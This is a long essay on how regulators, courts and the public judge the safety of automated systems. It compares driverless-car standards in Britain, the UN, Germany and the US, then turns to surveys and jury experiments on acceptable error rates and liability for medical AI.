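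Zipper also complains that governments could save lives more cheaply with devices that stop drivers exceeding the speed limit, smaller SUVs, traffic cameras, roundabouts and protected bike lanes. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, and neither has robotaxis. The Argument answers that cost-effectiveness is a test for public spending, and that allowing Waymo to operate costs taxpayers nothing.

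The objection fails as a reason to refuse permission because a city can build roundabouts and license driverless cars in the same year, as Zipper accepts. He worries that politicians will use the promise of driverless cars as an excuse to put off unpopular measures such as speed cameras, and they could certainly use RAND's figures to do so. But keeping the cars off the road would not make those measures more popular.

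Cheaper technology can make a computer driver look safer than it is. Koopman and Widen imagine driverless cars that are 10% safer than average only because all of them have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same car would be safer still with a person driving. They call this a "risk subsidy" because the braking system offsets the added danger of the computer driver. RAND's 10% threshold would allow such a car. The remedy is to compare it with a person driving an equally well-equipped car. For Waymo, evidence from newer human-driven cars suggests that this would make only a small difference.

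### Somebody to answer for the harm

When a person kills someone by careless driving, the victim's family can sue her and the state can prosecute her. Koopman and Widen describe a passenger who goes to sleep in a reclining seat because the manufacturer has told him the car will do the driving. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and the police arrest the passenger. When they wrote, it was unclear under American law who should be held responsible for a computer's negligence.

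Supporters of RAND's approach could rightly argue that, in choosing between technologies, fewer deaths matter more than having someone to blame for them. But Koopman and Widen point out that courts do not judge an individual death by weighing it against lives saved. Saving a thousand lives does not entitle someone to kill one person through negligence, and 40 years of perfect driving are no defence for running a red light while drunk. A company whose cars halve the death rate would likewise be answerable to the family of someone killed when one of those cars ignored a signal.

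Cars ten times as safe as people would leave fewer bereaved families, but no safety margin determines who is liable to those families. Koopman and Widen propose holding the computer driver to the standard of care that the law already applies to people, with the manufacturer as the responsible party. Legislators can do that at any level of safety, and should do it before the cars arrive so that bereaved families have someone from whom they can recover damages.

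Liability also makes up for a weakness in thresholds, which give a company little reason to improve its cars once they have passed. Koopman imagines a city whose driverless cars all drive like 18-year-olds. The cars have no single defect that a regulator could order the company to correct, and unlike real 18-year-olds, they might not get better with time. If the company had to pay for the crashes that better driving would have avoided, it would have a reason to improve the cars.

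## The standard of a careful and competent driver in British, UN and American rules

Koopman and Widen would hold a computer driver to the standard of care that the law applies to people. Britain plans to use a similar standard to decide which driverless cars may go on the road. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark, as does a UN regulation adopted in June 2026. When the UK government (2022) proposed this benchmark, it reasoned that the law already requires human drivers to be competent and careful, so it should require the same of machines. But "careful and competent" describes how someone drives rather than how often they crash, and regulators have found it hard to turn into a threshold.

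### Two aims in the British Act

Under the Act, the transport secretary can authorise a car to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary judges this for particular places and circumstances, so a car might qualify for city streets but not for country lanes.

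The minister must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles when deciding what is acceptably safe, and cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved the statement. The principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without those cars.

A car can meet one aim and fail the other. In the hypothetical city, sober and attentive drivers had 200 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and the average driver had 400. A car with a rate of 300 would make the roads safer by replacing average drivers, but it would fail the first aim. A car with a rate of 200 would meet the first aim but could fail the second by adding traffic. If people travelled more than two miles in such cars for every mile they used to drive, the city would have more injury crashes than before. The second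 aim accounts for the extra driving that worries Zipper, which a crash rate per mile leaves out.

The words "than it would otherwise be" also rule out a simple comparison of casualties before and after driverless cars arrive. The government hopes to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035, and driverless cars are only one of the means, so they would account for only part of that fall. Jervis, in *UK's battle for safer roads is in deadlock*, reports that 31,853 people were killed or seriously injured in the year to June 2026, up from 29,711 in 2023. Driverless cars can't have caused that rise, because Britain has them only in small trials.

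The Act also lets the minister act against cars already in use. She can suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation if it commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes the test, and can suspend it while she investigates a suspected infraction or failure. One infraction is enough, even if the car performs well on average. Companies commit an offence if they give false or misleading answers to a formal request for information, as Cruise did in its report to American investigators. The minister must publish conclusions every year about how the cars are performing.

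### Three standards before the Law Commissions

The choice of comparator was contentious from the start. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, consulted on three possible standards and reported the results in 2022. None of the three won a majority of the 89 responses:

| Standard | Responses in favour |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful driver | 22 |
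| As safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident | 5 |
| Safer overall than the average driver | 24 |
| A variation on these, or another approach | 38 |

Developers tended to favour the average driver as the standard. Five AI, a British company, argued that a stricter standard at the outset would be impossible to meet and to prove, and would deny the public the benefits in the meantime. Others wanted a margin over the average. One consultant suggested 20%, and the Institute of Highway Engineers suggested at least 75% fewer casualties, arguing that the industry had promised large reductions and should be held to them. Reimer, the MIT researcher, proposed starting with a margin of 5% or 10% and adding 5% every other year.

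Several respondents disagreed about what car the human driver in the comparison should have, as well as how skilled she should be. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, wanted to compare the machine with a competent person driving a car with the best driver assistance available. This would prevent the "risk subsidy" that Koopman and Widen describe, in which good brakes make up for a poor computer driver. Others said that a driverless bus should be at least as safe as an ordinary bus, which is much safer than a car.

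The Law Commissions also pointed out that the average driver's record includes the worst driving, which society treats as a crime, and that crash totals do not show this. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people from 2009 to 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving. If a regulator allows a machine to cause as much harm as the average driver, the allowance includes the harm done by drunk and disqualified drivers, but nobody goes to prison when the machine causes that harm. In the hypothetical city, drunk, tired or distracted drivers cause 240 of the 400 injury crashes per 100 million miles, so 60% of the allowance would come from driving that the law mostly condemns.

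This is a good reason to prefer the careful driver standard, but a car with an average crash rate need not crash the way a drunk driver does, and replacing average drivers with a slightly safer machine would still save lives. The argument is about what a regulator should officially accept as normal, so it may not persuade people who count only casualties.

The commissions concluded that the choice of standard was political and belonged to ministers. But they wanted the standard to be measurable, and expected it to matter mainly once cars were in use. Before then, regulators could assess known risks but not predict injuries precisely. Later, a clear standard would let regulators either reassure the public after a crash that the cars were still safe overall or take the cars off the road. The government chose the competent and careful driver as the standard. In its consultation on that choice,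 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

### The draft principles of June 2026

The Act allows ministers to require automated vehicles to be safer than careful and competent drivers. In draft principles published for consultation in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government chose parity with those drivers as the minimum. It stresses that this is already a higher standard than the average driver, who may be drunk, distracted or careless. It cites Waymo's American results as evidence that automated vehicles can be safer than the average driver, but notes that other companies may do worse.

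The department gives three main reasons for not requiring more than careful and competent driving. Nobody has defined a higher standard, and the behaviours people suggested for one largely matched those they suggested for careful and competent driving. A stricter British rule would go beyond the UN regulation and burden companies with extra requirements. The extra work would also delay cars that might save lives.

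The first reason is weak, because the department reports that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. The second supports keeping the same kinds of tests and paperwork as other countries, but doesn't show that parity is the right level. The third is RAND's argument, which is weak if good companies could meet a stricter standard anyway. The government also accepts that a higher standard could win more public support, as the DG Cities survey of December 2024 suggested.

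Some respondents had asked for a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department objects that trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, that crash rates differ between types of road, and that some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Crash figures also arrive too late to help the minister decide whether to authorise a car.

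A rough calculation supports the objection about trials. People drive about 330 billion miles a year in Great Britain, and someone is killed or seriously injured about once every 10 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's method, treating each casualty as a separate crash, implies that a fleet would have to drive 31 million miles without a death or serious injury to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than the average driver. The same test against careful drivers would take 62 million miles if their rate is half the average, as in the hypothetical city. Fifty trial cars each driving 40,000 miles a year would need 31 years to cover that distance.

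But the objection applies only to a target that must be met before authorisation. A commercial fleet of 2,000 cars with the same annual mileage could cover 62 million miles in about nine months, though any serious casualty would lengthen the test. A test that counted minor injuries would be quicker. The government could therefore have judged cars by their behaviour before authorisation and by a numerical target afterwards, which is close to what the Law Commissions had in mind, but the draft contains no such target.

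### Behaviours instead of crash rates

The draft has ten principles rather than a number, and most describe how a car should behave. It should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and follow instructions from the emergency services. It should also drive itself only within the limits it was designed for. Examiners can test many of these directly. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people, at first to assess commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, and it defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

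The tenth principle comes closest to defining the comparator. If a company uses data about human drivers to argue that its car is safe, the data should come from comparable places and adequately represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Waymo's published benchmark would fail this test even if the company collected it in Britain, because it includes everyone who drives. A comparison between motorway driving and the national average would also fail, because the average includes more dangerous roads. A company would struggle to find better data, because little is known about how many miles unimpaired, attentive drivers travel.

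The sixth principle, on risk transfer, is that a car should improve road safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This goes further than a limit on total harm. Koopman's imagined robotaxi, which triples the risk to pedestrians, would presumably fail. But the word "disproportionate" allows some increase, and the draft has no baseline for judging what is disproportionate. In the hypothetical city, the driverless car hurt 60 cyclists per 100 million miles and the average driver hurt 40, while crashes among everyone else fell by 220. An official might reject the car because of the 50% increase for cyclists, or might compare the 20 extra injured cyclists with the 220 crashes avoided and approve it.

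The first official's reading fits the rest of the document better, since the department writes that an overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group. It also fits what most respondents wanted. Of the 59 who answered a question about a fairness principle, 85% supported one, and many wanted every group to become safer. Motorcyclists have a particular worry, because motorcycles are less common than cars and may be harder to detect. In MCIA's *Autonomous Vehicles*, the head of the motorcycle industry's trade body warns that weak standards for detecting different road users could make the roads more dangerous. Even a rough limit on the increase in risk for each group would be easier for companies to design for than a word that officials can read either way.

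### What the public made of the standard

Before publishing the draft, the government asked members of the public what they thought of its comparator. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, three with drivers and three with people who don't drive. The 84 participants watched a video about driverless cars, questioned an expert, discussed casualty figures and sorted scenarios and types of evidence. They also answered surveys before and after:

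| Is careful and competent a reasonable benchmark? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38% | 73% |
| Not sure | 45% | 17% |
| No | 17% | 11% |

Most of the new support came from people who had been unsure. The researchers think it particularly helped that facilitators showed a graph of driving quality with the careful and competent driver well above the average one. People saw an average driver as too low a standard, and accepted the benchmark only when they understood that it was higher.

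Participants disagreed about how far above average the standard was. One thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others thought the standard should match the top 5%. A driver in Stirling complained of "15 different opinions about what it means". The researchers recommend criteria equivalent to "the very best drivers", which is much stricter than the government's draft standard of an unimpaired, undistracted, law-abiding driver. In the hypothetical city, sober and attentive people do 80% of the driving. Some of the 73% may therefore have approved a higher standard than the one the government has chosen. The sample was too small and too local to represent the country.

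Asked which one type of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world crash and injury figures, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Participants said they distrusted information straight from the companies, so a company's announcement that its car had passed the standard would probably reassure few of them.

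Organisations were more critical in an earlier call for evidence, which drew replies from 80 people and organisations. According to the Department for Transport's summary (2026), some thought the standard was too low for machines that never tire and can sense more than people can, and feared it would suggest that today's level of road deaths is acceptable. One suggestion was to require cars to be ten times safer than human drivers. Others said the standard was realistic and that a stricter one would raise costs, keep smaller companies out and cause delays.

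The complaint about accepting today's deaths is mistaken if careful and competent drivers are much safer than average. If every car in the hypothetical city matched its sober, attentive drivers, injury crashes would fall by half. But this reply depends on knowing how safe such drivers are, and the stronger objection is that the standard is undefined. Some respondents noted that British courts have no absolute test for careless driving, so lawyers cannot precisely define careful driving either. After the draft appeared, the transport technology association ITS UK backed it as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

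The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, the deadline given in the Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The principles remain a draft until both Houses of Parliament approve them. According to the department's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), ministers plan to present a final version in 2027 and expect the wider rules to be in place in the second half of that year.

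### The UN regulation and the safety case

On 24 June 2026, a week after Britain published its draft, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems. The Department for Transport quotes a version from before the vote, which requires these systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027. Countries that apply UN regulations of this kind generally accept one another's approvals, so a company need not repeat the same tests in each market. For this practical reason, the British government is reluctant to add a higher standard of its own.

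The regulation combines this comparator with a requirement that the system be free from unreasonable risk, and a system can meet one but not the other. Suppose a car crashes half as often as a careful driver but, like Cruise's, may drag someone trapped underneath it. The car does better than the comparator on average, but an official could still find the risk unreasonable because the company knows about the fault and can correct it. Some British respondents called the requirement too vague to apply, and others noted that it may not match the Act's wording, "acceptably safe".

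A manufacturer has to support its application with a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the car will stay out of closed lanes. The argument might be that the car recognises cones and signs, checks a database of planned closures and slows down when the two disagree. The evidence would be results from simulations, track tests and road trials of each step. A reviewer can then ask what happens if the cones are missing or the database is out of date. Without the argument, the reviewer would have only test results and couldn't tell which dangers the company had overlooked.

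Approval authorities also audit the company's safety management, meaning how it finds hazards, approves changes and responds to problems, and they assess whether its simulations and other test methods are credible. After approval, the company has to monitor its cars and report on how they perform. These duties cover changes that a single test can't, since the software on the road a year later may differ from the version that passed.

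Several industry respondents in Britain went too far in arguing that the safety case makes a comparison with human drivers unnecessary. A safety case can show that a company has dealt with each hazard it thought of, but someone still has to decide how much risk may remain, and human driving is an obvious standard for that decision. Other respondents objected that companies write their own safety cases, and compared this unfavourably with how governments license medicines and human drivers. The approval authority is meant to check safety cases independently, and how well it does so will depend on whether its staff understand the technology well enough to find the gaps.

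### Germany's positive balance of risks

An earlier and more lenient standard came from a German ethics commission appointed by the transport minister. In 2017 it concluded that a state could justify licensing automated cars only if they could be expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. The commission accepted that some risk was technically unavoidable and did not think this should keep the cars off the road. Its standard could therefore be met, whereas the later German rules, read literally, would prohibit every automated car.

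The natural comparison for this balance is with human driving as it is, including drunk and distracted drivers. The car with 300 injury crashes per 100 million miles would pass under Germany's formula but fail the first British aim, and so in principle would a car with 390. The British Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders told the Law Commissions that it supported a version of this idea, provided the cars also avoid unreasonable risks. Without that condition, a car with a glaring fault could pass if it did well enough elsewhere. The German commission recognized a related problem and held that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

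Both formulas are difficult to apply before deployment because officials can only forecast whether a new car will reduce harm. That is why "promised" is the important word in the German formula.

### American rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of either formula. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate problems and demand recalls. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but include no driving test for software, so a company can put a driverless system in a compliant car without first showing a federal official how well it drives. States fill some of the gap, as California does with its permits.

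The American system gets cars onto the road faster and produces the real-world evidence that Britain lacks, which the British government relies on when it cites Waymo. But it also allowed Cruise's cars on the road, and their early crash rate was much higher than that of the human drivers they were compared with. Federal regulators had no standard of comparison for judging either company.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was trying to address mishaps by developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Bills in Congress, including the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

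The value of an American safety case would depend on who examined it and when. Under the UN regulation, an authority reviews the document before approving the car. If a company only had to write a safety case and keep it on file, it would still have to think through its hazards, and investigators could use the document after a crash to see what the company had known. But nobody outside the company could check the document for missing hazards before someone was hurt.

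### From good behaviour to fewer injuries

Britain's approach rests on the Department for Transport's reasoning that if each car behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the cars together will be as safe as those drivers, and the roads will be safer. The step from similar behaviour to equal safety is plausible, but a test of behaviour can't establish it.

Such tests are good at finding particular faults. Uber's software could not predict the path of a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and an examiner who sent a dummy across a test track might have discovered this before Elaine Herzberg died. Tests can also measure skills that plausibly prevent crashes. According to one response to the Department for Transport, courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive a hazard and respond. At 30 mph, a car travels about 21 metres in that time. A machine that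 responds in half a second travels about 7 metres, so it starts braking about 14 metres sooner.

Estimating how often a car will hurt someone is much harder. Suppose pedestrians step out from behind parked vans once every 1,000 miles, and careful drivers injure one of them once every 5 million miles, or in one encounter out of 5,000. To be 95% confident that a machine does no worse, an examiner would need about 15,000 encounters without an injury. At 20 a day on a test track, that would take three years for a single kind of hazard. A simulator could run them all in an afternoon, but the result would be reliable only to the extent that it simulated pedestrians, vans and rain accurately.

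Even with a long list of such results, the examiner could not calculate a crash rate without also knowing how often each situation occurs and how bad the injuries would be. Some situations would be missing from the list because nobody had thought of them.

Companies may also design systems specifically to pass the test. The British Motorcyclists Federation (2025) warns that systems could pass a specified test but perform badly in other situations, as happened with vehicle emissions. Examiners can reduce this risk by varying the scenarios and keeping some secret. These precautions matter more for software than for human learners. A person who can cope with one roundabout can usually cope with the next, but software may fail at the second because of a shadow or an unusual sign.

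Even for people, passing a driving test is weak evidence of a low crash rate. Respondents to the government's call for evidence cited research showing that new drivers become significantly safer in the months after they pass, and that drivers aged 17 to 24 are involved in a fifth of collisions. Anyone in that age group who drives alone legally has passed the test. Society lets new drivers learn on the road partly because each one endangers only the people near one car, whereas a company could put the same inexperienced system in thousands of cars within a week.

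The Act lets the minister avoid that. She can authorise a car for a few streets, attach conditions, and extend or withdraw permission based on its record as it drives more miles. A behavioural test is a reasonable way to decide whether to start, but she then has to use the injury record to decide whether the car should continue. To judge that record against the Act's first aim, the government will need an estimate of how often careful and competent drivers injure someone on the same roads. Without one, the government could show in its yearly report that the cars are safer than the average driver, but not whether they meet the standard Parliament set.

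## How patients, doctors and juries judge errors by medical AI

Hospitals can measure how often radiologists are wrong by comparing their readings with those of experts, whereas nobody has good figures on how often careful drivers crash. People who work in radiology therefore have some idea of normal human performance. In 2022 a radiology department in Copenhagen asked its staff how many errors they would accept from a person and how many from an AI system.

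### The error rates that hospital staff accept

Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) describe, in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, how their department started using software that diagnoses knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and it misdiagnosed the first patient. Their own scepticism after this one mistake surprised them. The software had been wrong 13% of the time in an earlier test, so the chance of an error on the first patient was about one in eight. But the team could not say how many mistakes would be too many.

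In an anonymous phone poll at a morning conference, 45 people answered how often they would accept mistakes on knee osteoarthritis from radiologists and reporting radiographers, and how often from AI models. The respondents included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists and radiographers. On average, they would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from people and 6.8% from AI, so the AI would have to make about 40% fewer errors.

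These averages leave out one person, who would have accepted a 30% error rate from people and 80% from AI. With that answer included, the ratio falls to about 1.4, and the difference would probably no longer be statistically significant.

Even a multiple of 1.7 is far below the four to five that Chinese and Korean respondents wanted from driverless cars. One reason is probably that the stakes are lower, since a wrong diagnosis may lead to a needless scan or knee operation but is very unlikely to kill the patient. In Tianjin, too, the multiple was smaller for injuries than for deaths. The format may also have mattered. The Danish staff answered both questions in succession, which makes a large gap between the answers harder to justify to oneself, whereas each Tianjin respondent judged only one kind of car.

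The staff also had realistic expectations of people. In research settings, human readers disagree with experts on 10–14% of these X-rays, which is about the error rate the staff would accept from people. The Tianjin respondents, by contrast, would accept only about a ninetieth of the road deaths that human drivers cause. The software's 13% error rate was about the same as that of human readers, but nearly twice what the staff would accept from AI. Some of these "errors" may be honest disagreements, since experts also differ on how to read the same knee X-ray.

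Specialists often want AI to meet a stricter standard. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64% of respondents said that AI for screening should outperform the average specialist, and 80% said so of AI that advises a specialist. The figure may be higher for advisory AI, even though a specialist will check its output, because specialists see no point in taking advice from something less accurate than they are. Such AI could still help them if it made different mistakes. Some specialists want AI to match the best of them, a standard that nearly all of them would miss. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30% of Australian dermatologists said that its error rate must equal that of the best-performing dermatologist.

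*Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standard* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) argues for asking less of a machine than of a doctor, on grounds of cost-effectiveness and speed. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 scans to read, and its radiologists can read only 700 in time, with a 10% error rate. They give 630 patients a correct answer in time. Software that reads all 1,000 in time with a 13% error rate does so for 870. Lenskjold and his co-authors also raise the possibility of a lower standard, because they expect a shortage of radiologists. The argument depends on there being a shortage, and is much weaker for a patient who could have seen a radiologist that day.

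### Patients who prefer a doctor

Patients' doubts about medical AI are only partly about how often it errs. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less willing to use an automated provider than a human one with the same record. The paper attributes this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is unique about a patient. The reluctance disappeared when the machine tailored its care to the individual or a doctor oversaw its decisions.

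In three of the experiments, participants compared a human provider with an automated one that was equally good, slightly better or much better. They gave their preference on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favoured the machine. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, drew attention to the averages for the better machines:

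| Task | Machine slightly better | Machine much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4, so on average people preferred the better machine to the worse doctor, though less strongly than they preferred an equally superior human. Longoni and her co-authors replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020) that they had never meant that people always refuse AI. In their view, a dislike of machines is one consideration among several, and enough extra accuracy can outweigh it.

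The experiments don't establish how much safer than humans a medical AI must be. In one, participants weighed the type of provider against accuracy and price, and the type of provider affected their choices slightly more than accuracy did. But accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, so the most accurate option made about a third fewer errors than the least accurate. Accuracy would presumably have mattered more if the range had been wider.

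Patients' worry about being overlooked is partly reasonable. A doctor and a machine with the same average accuracy can differ in how accurate they are for a particular patient, and software trained mostly on pictures of pale skin may do badly on dark skin. A regulator can address this by requiring separate results for different groups of patients, but that wouldn't help a patient who simply wants someone to listen to her.

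Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, measured what makes people accept AI when they can't avoid it. They asked 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of imaginary clinic visits, in all of which AI diagnosed a rash from a photograph. The features of each visit varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one raised the chance that someone would choose it:

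| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| Training data representative of the US population | No information about training data | 11.9 |
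| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration | No approval | 11.1 |

Making the AI better than a specialist, rather than equal to one, added only 7.7 points, less than half of what a clinician's presence added. A hospital that wanted patients to accept its AI might therefore do better to put a clinician in the room than to wait for a more accurate system, though the clinician might not make the diagnosis more accurate. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, official approval raised the odds that people intended to use an AI device by 73%, while high rather than low performance raised them by 59%. An agency that approved devices too easily could therefore persuade people to use poor ones.

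Patients with the most experience of an illness may care less about who makes the decision. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, people with macular disease, which damages central vision, ranked ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared mainly about the error rate and whether anyone checked the result, and it made almost no difference whether the checker was a person or an AI. But 91% of the men in *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis* wanted a radiologist to look at their scan after a computer had, and only 52% would accept AI that outperformed radiologists. The questions may explain part of this difference, because the eye patients had to give up one thing to get another, whereas the men could ask for a radiologist without giving anything up.

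### Expecting a machine to be perfect

Swedish women interviewed about AI in breast screening were much more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a cancer than of an AI that did. They accepted that people make mistakes, but most expected healthcare technology to work without errors, according to *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*. Some asked why anyone would introduce a system that couldn't. Radiologists miss cancers too, so an imperfect system may still find more of them. But two of the women gave a better reason to be stricter with AI. They said it would repeat its mistake in patient after patient, while one radiologist could miss only a few cancers in a day. As with driverless cars, that is a reason to watch closely for repeated faults, but not to require a system that never misses anything.

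Many people now ask chatbots about their health, but still say in surveys that they would rather rely on a doctor. For a complex diagnosis, 63% of the 524 respondents in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* most trusted a doctor working without AI. Another 27% chose a doctor who makes the diagnosis and then confirms it with AI, and 8% chose an AI diagnosis that a doctor then reviews. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 44% of more than 13,000 patients trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis.

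People no longer preferred doctors when researchers hid who had written the advice. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology experiment, 300 people rated answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and some by a language model. They found the model's answers more trustworthy and satisfying, even when those answers were wrong, according to DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025). *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) reports a milder version of the result, in which people rated the model's inaccurate answers about the same as the doctors' answers. In both accounts, participants were bad at noticing medical errors. Patients' satisfaction with a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

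Patients can compare a chatbot's opinion with their doctor's. Most patients in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* said that using AI had maintained or strengthened their trust in doctors, often because the AI and the doctor agreed. If the two disagree and the patient is harmed, a jury may have to decide whether the doctor should have followed the AI's advice.

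### Doctors who follow or overrule AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors would judge a doctor who used AI. They recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks and met the other criteria. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor received AI advice on her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

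Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, and have no lay juries in such cases. The average ratings are easiest to compare by the dose that the patient received:

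| Dose given | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 study, participants rated the doctor 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whichever dose that was. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised her rating by only 0.68 points. Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would punish doctors who followed unorthodox advice from a computer, but the participants judged such doctors slightly less harshly than doctors who overruled the advice. They were also lenient towards doctors who had followed bad advice. In the experiments on supervised cars, by contrast, readers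 put most of the blame on the person who had failed to correct the machine.

Tacconelli and his co-authors describe their American results as a successful replication. The pattern is the same, but the effect is much smaller. The AI's support added only 0.42 points in 2023. Slightly different wording may explain some of the drop. Among the German public, the AI's support made little difference when the dose was unusual. Tobia and his co-authors had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common, but the American ratings so far do not show this.

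### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

The pressure to agree with AI looks stronger in an experiment on missed diagnoses by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist whose patient, or the patient's family, was suing over a missed abnormality. About half read about a brain bleed and the rest about a cancer. The radiologist had worked without AI, with an AI that also missed the abnormality, or with an AI that found it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided against the radiologist:

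| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found a bleed that the radiologist missed, the radiologist's chance of losing the lawsuit rose by about 17 percentage points. When the AI had missed it too, the chance did not change significantly unless participants also learned how rarely the AI missed anything.

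Bernstein suggests an explanation in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). People tend to think that "AI is magic", so they assume that a radiologist who contradicts it must have been careless. The Swedish women's expectation of flawless technology could have the same effect. Someone who believes that AI doesn't make mistakes will be as shocked when a doctor ignores its warning as when it misses a cancer.

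Disclosing the error rate gave participants a reason to doubt the AI. If half of its alarms are false, a careful radiologist has to dismiss many of them, and will sometimes dismiss a real one. In the brain bleed case, disclosure brought the radiologist's chance of losing back to about what it was without AI. The effect was much weaker for cancer, where the drop from 78.7% to 73.1% could easily be due to chance because each group had fewer than 140 people.

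Error rates can also mislead jurors, because neither rate in the experiment measures the share of bleeds the AI finds. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the AI flags 20 scans, half of them wrongly. It has found 10 bleeds and missed 10 among the 980 scans it cleared. As in the experiment, half of its alarms are false and about 1% of its all-clears are wrong, yet it misses half of all bleeds. If 100 of the 1,000 scans showed a bleed, an AI with the same two rates would miss only about eight. A bleed missed by an AI that finds 92% of them was probably hard to see, which helps excuse a radiologist who also missed it. The excuse is much weaker if the AI finds only half of all bleeds. A court that allows either error rate should also ask for the share of bleeds the AI detects, preferably in similar patients.

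### Deferring to the system or avoiding it

A radiologist who knew about these results could protect herself by accepting every alarm. In the example with 20 bleeds, she would then report bleeding in ten patients who had none. Some of them might be stroke patients who needed a clot-dissolving drug, which doctors withhold when there is bleeding. An AI meant to advise her would in effect be making the decision, and the hospital would lose a second judgement.

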